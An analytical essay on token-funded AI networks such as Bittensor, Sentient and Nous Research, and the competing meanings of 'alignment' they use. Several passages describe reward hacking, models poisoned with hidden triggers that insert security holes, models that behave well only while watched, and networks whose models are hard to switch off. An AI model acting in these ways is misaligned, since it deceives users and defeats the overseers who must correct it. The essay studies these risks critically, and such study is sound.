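# How Crypto-Economic AI Projects Have Handled and Framed Alignment Problems

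## How a token-funded AI network works

Crypto-economic AI networks coordinate AI work among independent parties by paying them in a blockchain token according to a published formula. Participants in some networks answer queries or train models, while those in others predict share prices or rent out computers. They may never learn one another's identities.

Token-funded AI networks are modeled on Bitcoin. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies so that no single operator can quietly rewrite it, and a token is a unit of value that exists only as entries on such a ledger. Bitcoin creates new tokens, called emissions, on a fixed schedule and gives them to "miners", people whose machines secure the ledger. AI networks keep the fixed schedule and the terms but pay miners for different work.

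The first token-funded AI projects date from 2017. That year, SingularityNET sold a token for use in a marketplace of AI services, and Numerai, a hedge fund, began rewarding outside data scientists in its own token. Bittensor followed in 2019. Weiss (2025), in *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer, just halved*, reports that its founder, Jacob Steeves, wanted to reuse Bitcoin's mechanics for AI, and that the network's token, TAO, had a market value of $2.7 billion by December 2025. Bittensor also has the fullest public record of these networks, so it is the natural example for learning the vocabulary.

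Bittensor's economic idea appears in *Incentivizing Intelligence*, a 2022 workshop paper by Hu, Dawn and Shaabana. The paper proposed a market in which AI systems assess one another's value. Each peer would train a neural network to learn how useful its neighbours were and rank them accordingly. The scores would accumulate on a ledger, and peers with high rankings would gain weight in the network. The design included a mechanism to resist collusion, an obvious risk when participants judge one another. Bittensor still runs a similar market, but now assigns judging to a separate group of participants.

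### One round, and 100 tokens

Bittensor consists of a blockchain and a set of separate markets called subnets. The blockchain only keeps the accounts, while participants do the AI work on their own machines. According to Bittensor's *The network*, each subnet has an owner, who registered it and defines its task and scoring rule. Miners do the task, and validators score the miners. To become a validator, a participant needs stake, which means tokens locked up by or for that participant. Stake gives the participant weight in decisions.

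Suppose a subnet with three miners and three validators pays for answers to questions. The validators hold 40, 35 and 25 units of stake. They send the miners questions, grade the answers, and post the grades to the chain. The first validator gives 60% of its points to miner A, the second gives 50% to miner B, and the third gives 70% to miner C. At the end of the round, which by default lasts 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, the chain combines the grades, giving more weight to validators with more stake and lowering any grade that too little stake supports.

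Suppose the subnet has 100 tokens of emissions to distribute. Under the standard split, 41 go to the miners, 41 to the validators and the people who back them, and 18 to the subnet's owner. The grades above come from a worked example in Bittensor's *Emissions*. Of the miners' 41 tokens, those grades give miner A 26.1% (10.7 tokens), miner B 41.0% (16.8) and miner C 32.8% (13.5). Miner A gets the least, even though the validator with the most stake rated it highest, because the other two validators did not agree.

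The validators' 41 tokens take one more step. A validator's portion depends on its stake and, as Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, explain, on how closely its scores match those of the stake-weighted majority. Much of that stake may belong to other people. A delegator is someone who holds tokens and places them behind a validator in return for a part of its earnings. The validator first deducts a fee, 18% by default according to Learn Bittensor's *Staking/delegation overview*, and its backers divide the rest in proportion to what each put in. If a validator's portion comes to 10 tokens, it keeps 1.8 as its fee, and delegators who supplied three quarters of the stake collect 6.15 of the remaining 8.2. (The 18% fee and the owner's 18% are unrelated.)

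Part of the validators' share in every subnet goes to holders who stake TAO in a general pool rather than in any one subnet. According to Bittensor, these holders received 5.8 of every 100 tokens paid out in a snapshot of one subnet, Targon, which left 35.2 for the subnet's own validators and their backers.

The 41/41/18 split was a fixed rule for years but is now a default. An upgrade in October 2026, listed in Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*, lets each subnet owner change the split once a week. The owner can take up to 33% and validators can get up to 50%, while miners must get at least 33%.

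### Keeping strangers honest

Bittensor is permissionless, meaning that anyone can join without approval or identification. This exposes it to Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many participants to collect more reward or influence. Validators gain little from this because their influence depends on how much they stake, so ten accounts with one unit each count for no more than one account with ten. But a miner could earn much more by submitting the same piece of work from a hundred accounts as if a hundred workers had produced it.

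The main defence against Sybil attacks is a registration fee. Learn Bittensor's *Miner* describes a non-refundable fee that each miner pays in TAO. A subnet has 256 places by default, and once it is full, each newcomer replaces the lowest-ranked participant whose initial grace period has ended. A Sybil attacker must therefore pay to register every false identity and then keep each one earning enough to hold its place.

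Many blockchains add a harsher penalty, slashing, which confiscates part of a participant's stake for proven misbehavior. On Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, validators who break certain specific protocol rules lose a significant amount of stake and their place in the system, as eth2book.info's *Slashing* explains. Slashing requires proof, and software can prove that someone signed two contradictory messages much more easily than it can prove that someone gave a lazy answer to a question.

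Bittensor has no such penalty for bad work by miners. Its *Registration collateral* describes the closest equivalent, an optional bond that is off by default. A subnet can lock part of a miner's entry price instead of destroying it, and the miner gradually recovers the locked part by earning. If validators decide that a miner is cheating, they stop scoring it. The miner then stops earning, and the rest of its bond stays locked permanently unless validators start scoring it again. No court or program decides whether the miner cheated, so the soundness of the penalty depends on the validators' judgment.

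### What decides how much a subnet gets

In practice, subnets compete for a limited supply of tokens rather than receiving a set amount, like the 100 in the example. The rule for dividing that supply has changed several times.

Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators voted on each subnet's share of new TAO, and participants received TAO directly. On 13 February 2025, an upgrade named Dynamic TAO replaced the vote with a market price. It gave every subnet its own token, which trades against TAO in a pool attached to the subnet. Holders back a subnet by swapping TAO for its token, which raises the token's price. Miners, validators and owners now earn the subnet's token, so the value of the 100 tokens depends on their market price. New TAO goes to the subnet's pool, where it either adds to the reserves or buys the subnet's token.

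From November 2025 to June 2026, according to Learn Bittensor's *Emission*, each subnet's share depended on the net flow of TAO into it instead of its price. TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* describes how someone who owned several subnets could exploit this measure. They could buy into one subnet, collect the boost, sell out, and move the same money to the next, while the sale counted less and less against the first. The network went back to using prices in June 2026.

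The rule in force in late November 2026 has three steps. The chain first works out each subnet's moving-average token price as a fraction of the total across all eligible subnets. It then marks that fraction down by whatever proportion of miner pay went to accounts belonging to the subnet's owner. Finally it applies an "emission gate", which Taostats' *Tao Emission* dates to 27 July 2026 and which shrinks small shares far more than large ones. Write *s* for a subnet's share after the second step and θ for a midpoint, by default the share of the subnet ranked 32nd. The gate lets through a proportion

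1 / (1 + (θ/*s*)³)

of the subnet's share, and the chain rescales the results so that they add up to the whole. A subnet exactly at the midpoint keeps half. One with twice the midpoint share keeps eight ninths, and one with half of it keeps a ninth.

The gate's stated purpose was to stop paying for idle subnets. Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) said that a subnet nobody used still collected a share of every block's emissions, which had pushed the price of a slot to about 1,300 TAO. By the document's calculations, at July 2026 prices the gate would raise the top eight subnets' combined share from 32.8% to 52.7% and cut the combined share of the 94 subnets below the threshold from 38.4% to 12.5%. Total emissions had already fallen in December 2025, when Bittensor's first "halving" cut them from 7,200 TAO a day to 3,600.

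This formula uses the price of a subnet's token as a proxy for the quality of the subnet's answers or models, on the theory that buyers will examine the work before they pay. Some surely do, but others may buy because they expect the price to rise, and the formula treats both kinds of purchase the same.

### Four kinds of project

Bittensor and SingularityNET are both markets for AI output, but they pay workers differently. On SingularityNET, developers list AI services in a blockchain registry, customers pay for them through an escrow, and the models run off the blockchain (Mafrur, 2025, *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*). Bittensor miners can earn all their income from emissions, which are newly issued tokens, without any outside customers. In 2024 SingularityNET agreed to merge its token with the tokens of Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol under the name Artificial Superintelligence Alliance.

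Prediction tournaments are narrower. Numerai's entrants build models that forecast the stock market and stake the fund's token on them. Numerai rewards good forecasts with more tokens and destroys part of the stake behind bad ones. It scores forecasts against what the market later does, so entrants gain nothing by trying to please a judge. Few AI tasks can be scored against real outcomes in this way.

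In shared training, many machines train one model together over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) reviewed the field and found it small but growing about twentyfold a year. The largest shared training runs had used roughly a thousandth of the computing power used to train the biggest models of the time. The largest active network was Templar, a Bittensor subnet then training a model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Gensyn, another shared-training project, opened a public test network in March 2025.

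Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis, three of the best-known names in shared training, fit the definition of a crypto-economic network only loosely because they had not issued a tradable token by the end of 2025. Approved contributors did the training for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, and for the 40-billion-parameter Consilience run of 2025 on Psyche, Nous Research's training network. Pluralis trained one of its models with volunteers. These projects show that models can be trained across scattered machines, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens when anonymous people do the work for money. Prime Intellect moved closer to that in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 machines and took contributions from the public.

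Computing marketplaces such as Akash, which opened its main network in 2020, and io.net, which issued its token in 2024, sell machine time. Owners of graphics chips rent them out, and customers run whatever they like on them. The network does not need to assess the quality of AI models. Its main problem is making sure that the advertised hardware exists and does what the customer paid for.

### Three terms from AI safety

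Model alignment means that an AI model's behavior and goals match what people intend, regardless of how its makers were paid. A network could reward every participant exactly as designed and still produce a model that deceives its users.

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores highly in a way its designers did not want. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game for points, and it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race.

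Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops measuring well once it is used as a target. It applies to people as much as to machines, because people whose pay depends on a number work to raise that number.

The guide to registration bonds in Bittensor's documentation describes a hypothetical subnet that pays for trading signals and grades them by the Sortino ratio, which compares returns with the losses along the way. A miner can submit a strategy that makes small gains nearly every day but will eventually lose everything. Its ratio looks excellent for months. The miner pays 10 TAO to enter, collects 80 TAO before the crash, keeps the profit of 70 TAO, and comes back under a new name.

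Bittensor proposes locking 9 TAO of the 10 TAO entry fee as a bond and releasing 0.2 TAO for each TAO the miner earns. A cheat who still collects 80 TAO would recover the whole bond and net 79, compared with 70 under a nonrefundable fee. A cheat caught early would leave part of the bond locked, but would lose no more than under a nonrefundable fee of the same size. The change mainly helps honest miners, whose unrecoverable cost falls from 10 TAO to 1, so a subnet could charge much more for entry.

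## What these projects mean by alignment

Bittensor's bond for trading signals ties a miner's earnings more closely to the interests of the subnet, and crypto projects usually call that alignment. AI safety researchers use the same word for a property of a model. Other projects use it for obedience to an owner, or for the good of humanity. A single document can move between two or three of these uses, so each needs a name:

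- Incentive alignment: a participant earns most by doing what the network wants.
- Loyalty: a model does what a particular owner, user or community wants, even when others try to change it.
- Shared benefit: AI serves humanity as a whole because many people own and govern it.
- Model alignment: a model's own behavior and goals match what people intend.

### Incentive alignment

Suppose an honest answer costs a miner 3 tokens of computing and earns 10, while copying someone else's answer costs nothing. Validators catch a copy with probability *p* and then pay nothing for it. Honest work brings in 7 tokens and copying brings in 10(1 − *p*) on average, so honesty pays better once *p* is above 0.3. More generally, a payment scheme is incentive-aligned when

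*R*(honest) − *C*(honest) > *R*(*d*) − *C*(*d*)

for every dishonest option *d*, where *R* is the expected reward and *C* the cost.

Bittensor's whole design is meant to meet this condition. The registration fee, the optional bond and the rule that pays validators for agreeing with the majority are there to make honest work the best-paid choice. But the condition depends only on pay and effort, so a subnet that bought convincing phishing emails could meet it as well as one that bought medical advice.

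Some of Bittensor's builders expect payment to achieve a great deal. Macrocosmos, the company behind the subnet for training models from scratch, gave its white paper the alternative title "Incentives Are All You Need", after "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. The company reported that the subnet had produced models with 700 million and 7 billion parameters that beat gpt2-large and falcon-7b, two well-known models of similar size. This is decent evidence that payment can produce capable models, but such comparisons don't measure whether a model deceives its users.

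### Loyalty to a community

Sentient, a foundation that wants communities to own AI models and earn money from them, has defined loyalty in three ways. In *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), a loyal model enforces its owner's policies by giving good answers only to queries that come with a permission the owner has issued. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) replaces the owner with a community and defines loyalty as ownership, alignment and control together. Ownership means people can use the model only with the community's approval, and the community shares the proceeds. Alignment means the model's values match the community's consensus. Control means the model performs certain functions, which the community has chosen, in a fixed and predictable way. Sentient's model card for *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B* defines loyalty as keeping its allegiance to freedom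 and crypto "even under immense duress".

Dobby is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that Sentient retrained to hold libertarian and pro-crypto views. The model card compares it with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a request to play an economics professor and open a class on why crypto is worthless. GPT-4o wrote the lecture, while Dobby's response called the idea lazy and praised Bitcoin. Sentient presents this as a success, and it is one by Sentient's own definition of alignment as loyalty to a community. But a model trained for that loyalty may not do what its user asks, as happened here.

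Oh and colleagues propose to collect the community's views through smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, and to weight each member's views by stake. Weighting by stake guards against Sybil attacks, as it does among Bittensor's validators, but gives large holders more say over the model's values than small ones. Dobby came from a small campaign that did not use smart contracts, so it is weak evidence that the full method would work.

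Anyone who can download a model can also retrain it, and Oh and colleagues concede that attempts to make a model's values survive retraining have had little success. They instead place constraints on the people who run the model. A host must sign an agreement, lock up stake, and get a signed permission from Sentient's platform for every query. Before handing over the model, Sentient trains it to give slightly improbable answers to thousands of secret questions, called fingerprints. Provers pose as ordinary users and ask the host's service one of these questions. If the service gives the trained answer and the host has no permission for that query, the host loses its stake.

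The fingerprints can also show that a chatbot runs on the community's model. The host also loses its stake if provers then establish that it has altered the model's values, for example by training it to refuse political questions. In Oh and colleagues' tests, about 4,000 fingerprints survived retraining, but fewer than 100 did when the questions and answers were randomly paired English phrases. A fingerprint is much easier to verify than a change of values because it has one right answer, while provers would have to judge whether a model still shares a community's outlook.

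### Loyalty to a user

Nous Research's founders were AI researchers who took up blockchain for coordination and incentives, according to Fortune (2025). In *Freedom at the frontier*, which introduced the Hermes 3 model, the company set out to make AIs that "seamlessly align to individuals", whereas Sentient emphasizes alignment to a community. Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) called the model "neutrally-aligned" in *Hermes 3 Technical Report*. They removed refusals from its training data and trained it to follow instructions exactly, including the system prompt, a standing instruction written in advance by whoever deploys the model.

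Teknium and colleagues argued that language models have very little agency of their own and that people supply it by building systems around them. They concluded that guardrails belong in those systems, and that a model that refuses on moral grounds closes off lines of thought before anyone has acted on them. This is partly right, since a novelist and a fraudster may type the same request, and an application often has more information about its users than the model does. But Nous publishes its models' weights, so anyone can run Hermes on their own machine without guardrails around it. The argument about agency is also weaker now that Nous makes Hermes Agent, software that lets a model carry out long tasks by itself. Nous Research reports on its *Nous Blog* that the agent reorganized its own code with 1,393 subagents over about nineteen active hours, cutting the Python code outside its tests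 by 34.4%.

Nous built its view of refusals into a benchmark. For *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. Models earn points for not refusing, except in three categories where they earn points for refusing: harm specific to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, xAI's Grok 4 scored 51.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 11.3. The results table lists this benchmark under "Alignment", so outside those three categories a model counts as better aligned if it grants more of these requests, though many safety researchers would reverse much of that ranking.

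Nous Research's *Hermes 4 14B* offers "Frontier Capabilities Aligned to You", but "you" can be more than one person. In an app that runs on Hermes, a business writes the system prompt and a customer types the questions, and the model cannot satisfy both when they want different things. That conflict will probably come up more often now that Nous has raised $90 million to bring its agent to businesses (Dina, *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, October 2026).

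Nous has not always left the choice of values to the user. In 2026 it retrained one of Alibaba's Qwen models to reinforce "Western values" and measured the change with 803 prompts in seven categories.

### Benefit to humanity

SingularityNET's stated mission is to create a decentralized, democratic, inclusive and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who co-founded the project and helped popularize the term AGI, expects an AGI to reflect the purposes of whoever builds it. He thinks a company would build it for profit and a government for power, so he wants a network without a single owner, in which many people contribute to the system and have a say in its direction.

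Other projects share part of this view. Oh and colleagues complain that a few companies chose the data and values behind today's models without consulting humanity. Nous Research wants powerful AI "in the hands of the many rather than the privileged few".

I would be a long way from a token vote to the good of humanity, even if the vote ran perfectly.

 

Token holders are people who wanted tokens and could afford them, and votes weighted by stake favor the largest holders. Even a perfectly representative body could not make an AGI adopt the goals it voted for if nobody knew how to give an AGI stable goals.

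### Model alignment

Aurelius, Bittensor's subnet 37, uses "alignment" roughly as AI safety researchers do. Its *Introduction* describes a system for finding and verifying "alignment failures in large language models", and its *Protocol Architecture* says that miners write prompts to draw unsafe, biased or deceptive output from a model. In an interview in TAO Daily's *Aurelius (Subnet 37) Analyzes the Case for Decentralized AI Alignment*, founder Austin McCaffrey defined alignment as teaching a model how to act, whereas training teaches it how to think.

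Aurelius also relies on incentive alignment, but only as a tool. McCaffrey has explained that it uses incentives to get participants to produce examples of misalignment at scale. Miners could earn their pay exactly as the designers intended and still produce data that doesn't make any model safer.

McCaffrey objects to leaving alignment to the leading AI companies. He thinks they trade off safety against performance, and that their methods become narrow and predictable. Aurelius therefore does not assume that a central authority can define alignment. But its validators still need a definition to score by, and at launch they took one from standard moderation tools.

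In the abstract of a later, more ambitious white paper, Aurelius claims that alignment emerged in biology because it was the best strategy, and proposes simulating worlds in which agents live with the consequences of their actions. A model trained on records of those worlds would learn to weigh others' interests along with its own. Aurelius calls this "experiential alignment" and says the method could in principle align models of any capability. The biological premise looks shaky, since natural selection also produced parasites and cheats. The abstract also reports no trained model as evidence.

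### Buterin's comparison

The idea that crypto and AI safety researchers can learn from each other is older than all of these projects. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described it in July 2016, weeks after an attacker drained tens of millions of dollars from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. The attacker used a function for splitting the fund, which worked as coded but not as its developers intended.

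*Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More* (Buterin, 2016) argues that cryptoeconomics, the design of payments and penalties for blockchains, faces the same basic problem as research on existential risks ("x-risks"), which are dangers to humanity's survival. Each field tries to regulate a smart, unpredictable system with a simple one that is hard to change afterwards. A superintelligent machine told to cure cancer might decide that killing everyone is the most reliable method, and if its makers rule that out, it might freeze everyone instead. Similarly, a blockchain's fixed algorithm has to steer people who are free to look for ways around it. Buterin describes AI safety as agents with an IQ of 150 controlling agents with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics as agents with an IQ of 5 controlling agents with an IQ of 150.

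Buterin thought that several safeguards might carry over. The DAO's rules imposed a long delay on every action, which gave people time to organize a rescue. Some developers were giving human curators enough power to stop an attack but too little to carry out a serious one, which he likened to research on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. Software can also prove limited facts about other software, such as that an action cannot happen in less than seven days. He granted that the two problems differ, and that nobody can prove "honesty" in general, because human values are too complex to write down.

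The essay reappeared in *Proof of Stake*, a collection of Buterin's essays, and its central passage opened the program of a 2023 workshop, *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol*. Xinyuan Sun gave a talk there on the uses and limits of crypto-enforced commitments for reducing AI risk. Buterin's later argument for "defensive acceleration", which favors building protective technologies first, is separate from the essay's.

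The comparison holds up well for loopholes. The DAO's attacker, the miner with the doomed trading strategy and the boat-racing program all exploited a gap between a written rule and its purpose. Delays and independent checks can help in each case because they do not require the designer to foresee the gap.

The comparison between miners and models is weaker for motives. Miners already want money when they join the network, so the designer can change their behavior by changing the pay. Reward in AI training changes the model itself by strengthening whatever led to high scores. The finished model may pursue something that merely went along with high scores during training, without wanting reward at all, and there may be no reward left to withhold. Sentient's design reflects this difference, since the threat of losing stake influences hosts but only training changes the model. Likewise, when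 a miner uses a model to do the work, the payment goes to the miner.

The gap in ability between overseers and what they oversee also matters. Ethereum's rules may have little intelligence of their own, but the people who maintain them are about as clever as the people who attack them. After the DAO theft, the maintainers debated for weeks and then changed the ledger to return the money. Overseers could not count on a similar chance to discuss and undo the harm caused by a system far smarter than themselves.

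### One model, four verdicts

A subnet could train a language model with every miner doing honest work for fair pay, and the model could exactly follow instructions that the subnet's token holders voted on. If a user asked for a plan to defraud pensioners and the token holders approved, the model would still write an effective one.

| Sense | Is the model aligned? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive alignment | Yes | Miners earned most by working honestly |
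| Loyalty | Yes | The model obeyed both its holders and its user |
| Shared benefit | No | Many people governed it, but it harmed outsiders |
| Model alignment | Disputed | It depends on whose intentions count |

Strictly speaking, incentive alignment is a judgment about the network, not the model. Someone who cared only about procedure might also say the model meets the standard of shared benefit because the token holders voted, although the pensioners probably had no tokens and so could not vote.

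McCaffrey's account of model alignment requires behavior that is safe and grounded in human values, so the model fails it. Some AI safety researchers use a narrower definition, under which a model is aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. They would call this case the misuse of an aligned model. If the model has other aims and does what the holders want only while they are watching, it fails the narrower definition too, even though every miner has still received fair pay for honest work.

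### Published policies and safety tests

Sentient published a safety test alongside Dobby, using Sorry-Bench, a public set of contentious or harmful requests. Sentient reported that some guardrails broke, such as those on profanity and financial advice, but that the model remained robust on dangerous and criminal questions. *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B* leaves responsibility for misuse with users. For usage rules, it points to Meta's license for Llama 3.3, which comes with an acceptable-use policy.

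Nous Research tested how often Hermes 4 refuses requests and released all the answers from its evaluations, so outsiders can rescore them for safety. Hermes 3's final evaluations covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, truthfulness and instruction-following, but not harmful requests. In August 2026, Nous's index of its own pages listed a statement of development principles and a research thesis, but no safety or usage policy. The index is selective, so a policy may exist elsewhere.

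Aurelius tests other developers' models, and McCaffrey plans to sell such testing as a service. Bittensor and SingularityNET are marketplaces, where whoever runs a subnet or lists a service is mainly responsible for safety checks. Bittensor's emission formula has no term for these checks, so doing them raises a subnet's income only if buyers of the subnet's token care about them.

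## The case that spreading control makes AI safer

Ben Goertzel wants an AGI without a single owner because he distrusts the purposes of companies and governments. Others go further and argue that AI becomes safer when more people control it. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. It describes a method called Protocol Learning, in which many independent participants train one model over the internet and own shares of it in proportion to the computing they contribute. A share is a credential that lets its holder query the model or sell that right. The model stays split across the participants' machines.

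Long's company, Pluralis Research, is building such a system, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the company's funding at $7.6 million. Long therefore has a commercial reason to find the method safe. But he openly describes what he considers its worst risk, that such a model is hard to switch off, which he named the No-Off Problem.

His case has four premises:

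1. A few companies controlling powerful AI is itself a major danger.
2. Pooled training would weaken the race between companies.
3. Public data and methods would expose poisoned models.
4. Shared governance would prevent harmful modification.

Any of these could be true without the others. Long concludes that Protocol Learning reduces the overall risk from advanced AI. For that to be true, the benefits must also outweigh the No-Off Problem, and he quantifies neither.

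### Concentrated control

Long asks what would happen if schools everywhere adopted AI tutors built on a handful of models. A tutor can safely explain integration by parts, but students will also ask it whether oligopolies are a bad thing. The answers would come from a few companies that keep their training methods secret, instead of from competing books and teachers. Most countries cannot afford to train a leading model, so they too would depend on models from abroad, and governments their citizens did not elect would set the rules.

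Vitalik Buterin points out that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees (quoted in Nielsen, 2023, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*). He fears that similar technology could let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control an entire country. Dictators also need soldiers willing to fight, and an army of robots would remove that check.

The main argument against spreading control is that concentration makes AI easier to regulate. Kryś and colleagues point out that the large data centres that train leading models are easy to detect and belong to a few owners, so a government knows which facilities and owners to regulate. Wider distribution would also give powerful AI to more people who want to misuse it.

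Buterin replies that people don't trust anyone to hold that much power. In nine Twitter polls, he asked whether people would rather give one group a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. The groups included companies, governments and international bodies. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen notes that Buterin's followers tend to be people who want alternatives to state-run currency, so the polls are poor evidence about the wider public. But the premise doesn't depend on the polls, because the dangers that Long and Buterin describe are plausible whatever the respondents think.

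It is less clear that control would stay spread out. Buterin himself doubts "polytheistic AI", the idea that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Trying to maintain that sort of balance among the groups that build on Ethereum made him worry that it is unstable. He also expects the strongest AI to pull ahead quickly once AIs can improve themselves. Nielsen agrees, since information markets very often end up with one dominant company. So even if concentrated control is a grave danger, starting with many owners may only postpone it.

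### The race between companies

Long thinks companies neglect safety because they fear that rivals will get ahead. He argues that if a pooled effort could build better models than any single company, companies would gain more by joining it than by competing with it.

His evidence that a network could grow so large comes from Bitcoin. Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, and Long calculates that they would draw 0.24 gigawatts at full power. Bitcoin mining used an estimated 150 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, which averages about 17 gigawatts, roughly 70 times the draw of Meta's chips. Volunteer networks had never come close to either scale. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked in 2020 at less than a hundredth of the theoretical computing power of Meta's chips. Long concludes that a network can compete only if it pays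 people.

The comparison shows that money can attract an enormous amount of hardware, but Bitcoin's specialized machines cannot train a neural network. The companies have also kept growing. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest training runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which would shrink Bitcoin's lead from 70 times to between three and four times. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because they can quickly copy any technique that makes decentralized training work better. The most advanced chips also depend on very fast memory that most people outside those companies cannot afford. When Epoch AI reviewed the largest shared training runs in 2025, they were still tiny compared with the companies' own.

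Long's partial answer is that companies can contribute their own clusters to a network and earn ownership. But a company that did so would get a large share, and he accepts that participants with more computing power would have more influence.

Pooling might also shift the race to rival networks instead of ending it. Long expects payment to push contributors toward the most useful models at the lowest cost. If one network paused for three months of safety tests while another kept training, contributors who want a return would have a reason to switch, just as customers might leave a cautious company. This makes the race premise the weakest of the four.

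### Poisoned models

A poisoned model behaves well in ordinary use but has a hidden harmful behavior that someone planted during training. For instance, it might write sound code but leave a security hole whenever a particular bank's name appears. Customers would judge the model by its usefulness and might never notice. Long argues that Protocol Learning solves this because everyone would know the model's design, its data and any later changes. He describes this as "removing this entire risk category", which for him also includes harmful behavior that emerges by accident.

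That claim is too strong, because a training set can contain trillions of words, and publishing it doesn't mean that anyone will recognize the few hundred documents that matter. Accidental behavior may leave nothing suspicious in the data. Paying strangers to train the model also lets a malicious participant submit a false update without touching the public data. Long discusses this danger elsewhere in the paper. One of the defences he cites works only if no more than about 9% of participants are malicious, and it does not extend to models split across many machines, which is the arrangement he proposes. He also concedes that nobody has an effective way to prove that an update to a leading model came from honest computation.

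A more sensible version of the premise is that openness makes poisoning easier to investigate. If someone discovers that the model sabotages one bank's code, investigators can search the published training data for the bank's name and check who submitted which updates. Outsiders cannot do that with a company's secret data. But a single company or university could also publish its data and methods, so this is an argument for openness more than for shared ownership.

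### Harmful modification

A criminal could download a model's weights (its learned parameters) and retrain it to remove safeguards, much as Sentient retrained Llama to make Dobby. In Protocol Learning, nobody could obtain all the weights, so any change would have to go through the network's shared governance. Long argues that many participants would have to agree before anyone could use the model for harm.

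Buterin's experience suggests that large groups struggle to agree on what counts as harm. He advised Gitcoin Grants, which funds public projects through a formula based on what many individual donors support. In the fourth round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers, whose work some people considered harmful. Buterin proposed letting donors also pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. He concluded, in a passage Nielsen quotes, that decentralized groups handle harms much worse than benefits, and that even very democratic organizations often leave decisions about harms to a central board.

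Long could reply that his network doesn't need to agree on what is harmful. If a change requires approval, a divided group will leave the model as it is. That is an advantage over open weights, where one person can change the model alone. But a divided group would also fail to approve repairs. If users found a way to get instructions for a bioweapon, the participants who earned money from unrestricted access could hold up the fix.

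People can also misuse a model without changing its weights. They can find prompts that get around its safeguards, or attach an adapter, a small add-on that alters the model's behavior. Petals, a volunteer network that Long cites, lets its users share such adapters. A protocol network would have to control adapters too, or anyone could change the model's behavior without a vote. The premise also depends on power over the network being shared, which is doubtful where the founders keep control.

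### Why nobody may see the weights

Long's design has to keep the model's weights inside the network for financial reasons. Running a model across scattered machines costs more than running it in one data centre, so anyone who copied the finished model could offer the same service for less. The trainers' credentials would then lose their value, and few people would pay to train the model in the first place. Long therefore requires that no person or group can extract a usable copy with less computing power than it would take to train the model from scratch.

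Withholding the weights also hinders safety researchers. Asking a model questions may not reveal a hidden behavior, because the behavior may need a trigger that nobody thinks to try. With the weights, researchers can examine the model's internals, retrain it to see what surfaces, and run unlimited tests without permission. The training records that Long would publish are no substitute, because they show what went into the model but not what it learned.

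| | Closed company model | Openly released weights | Long's protocol model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the training data? | Usually only the company | Everyone, if the developer publishes it | Everyone |
| Who can inspect the weights? | The company and people it invites | Everyone | No one outside the network |
| Who can retrain the model? | The company | Everyone, including criminals | The network, if its members agree |

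Open weights let researchers examine a model, but they also let criminals retrain it. Long's system locks the weights to prevent such retraining, though this gives up much of the scrutiny that people usually expect from open AI. That loss weakens his own argument about poisoned models.

A network might ease the problem by letting researchers run approved tests on the pieces of the model where they are stored. It would have to ensure that the results did not leak the weights. The members who approved the tests would also have a conflict of interest, because they would lose money if the model turned out to be unsafe. Companies that invite outside testers have the same conflict.

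### Defensive acceleration

Buterin shares Long's fear of concentrated power but not his confidence in building larger models. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that called for more technology and freer markets. Buterin agreed that technology had done enormous good, but argued that people must choose which kinds to develop because the pursuit of profit will not lead to the right ones. His alternative, "defensive acceleration" or d/acc, is to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, especially those that work without a powerful central authority.

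Buterin regards AI as a new kind of mind that could overtake humans and possibly cause their extinction, so he is willing to slow it down, unlike those who think more open AI is always safer. Bitcoinist quotes his proposal for what to do if legal liability for harm proved too weak. The chips in the most powerful AI computers would stop working unless several international bodies signed off every week. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's computing capacity by 90–99% for a year or two. A network that trained models on ordinary consumer chips might avoid these controls, so Long's project could undermine Buterin's proposal if it succeeded.

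Buterin has repeatedly opposed rushing to superintelligence. When a developer described an autonomous AI agent in February 2026, Buterin objected that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs was bad for the world, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. He thought such agents currently produced low-quality content instead of solving people's problems.

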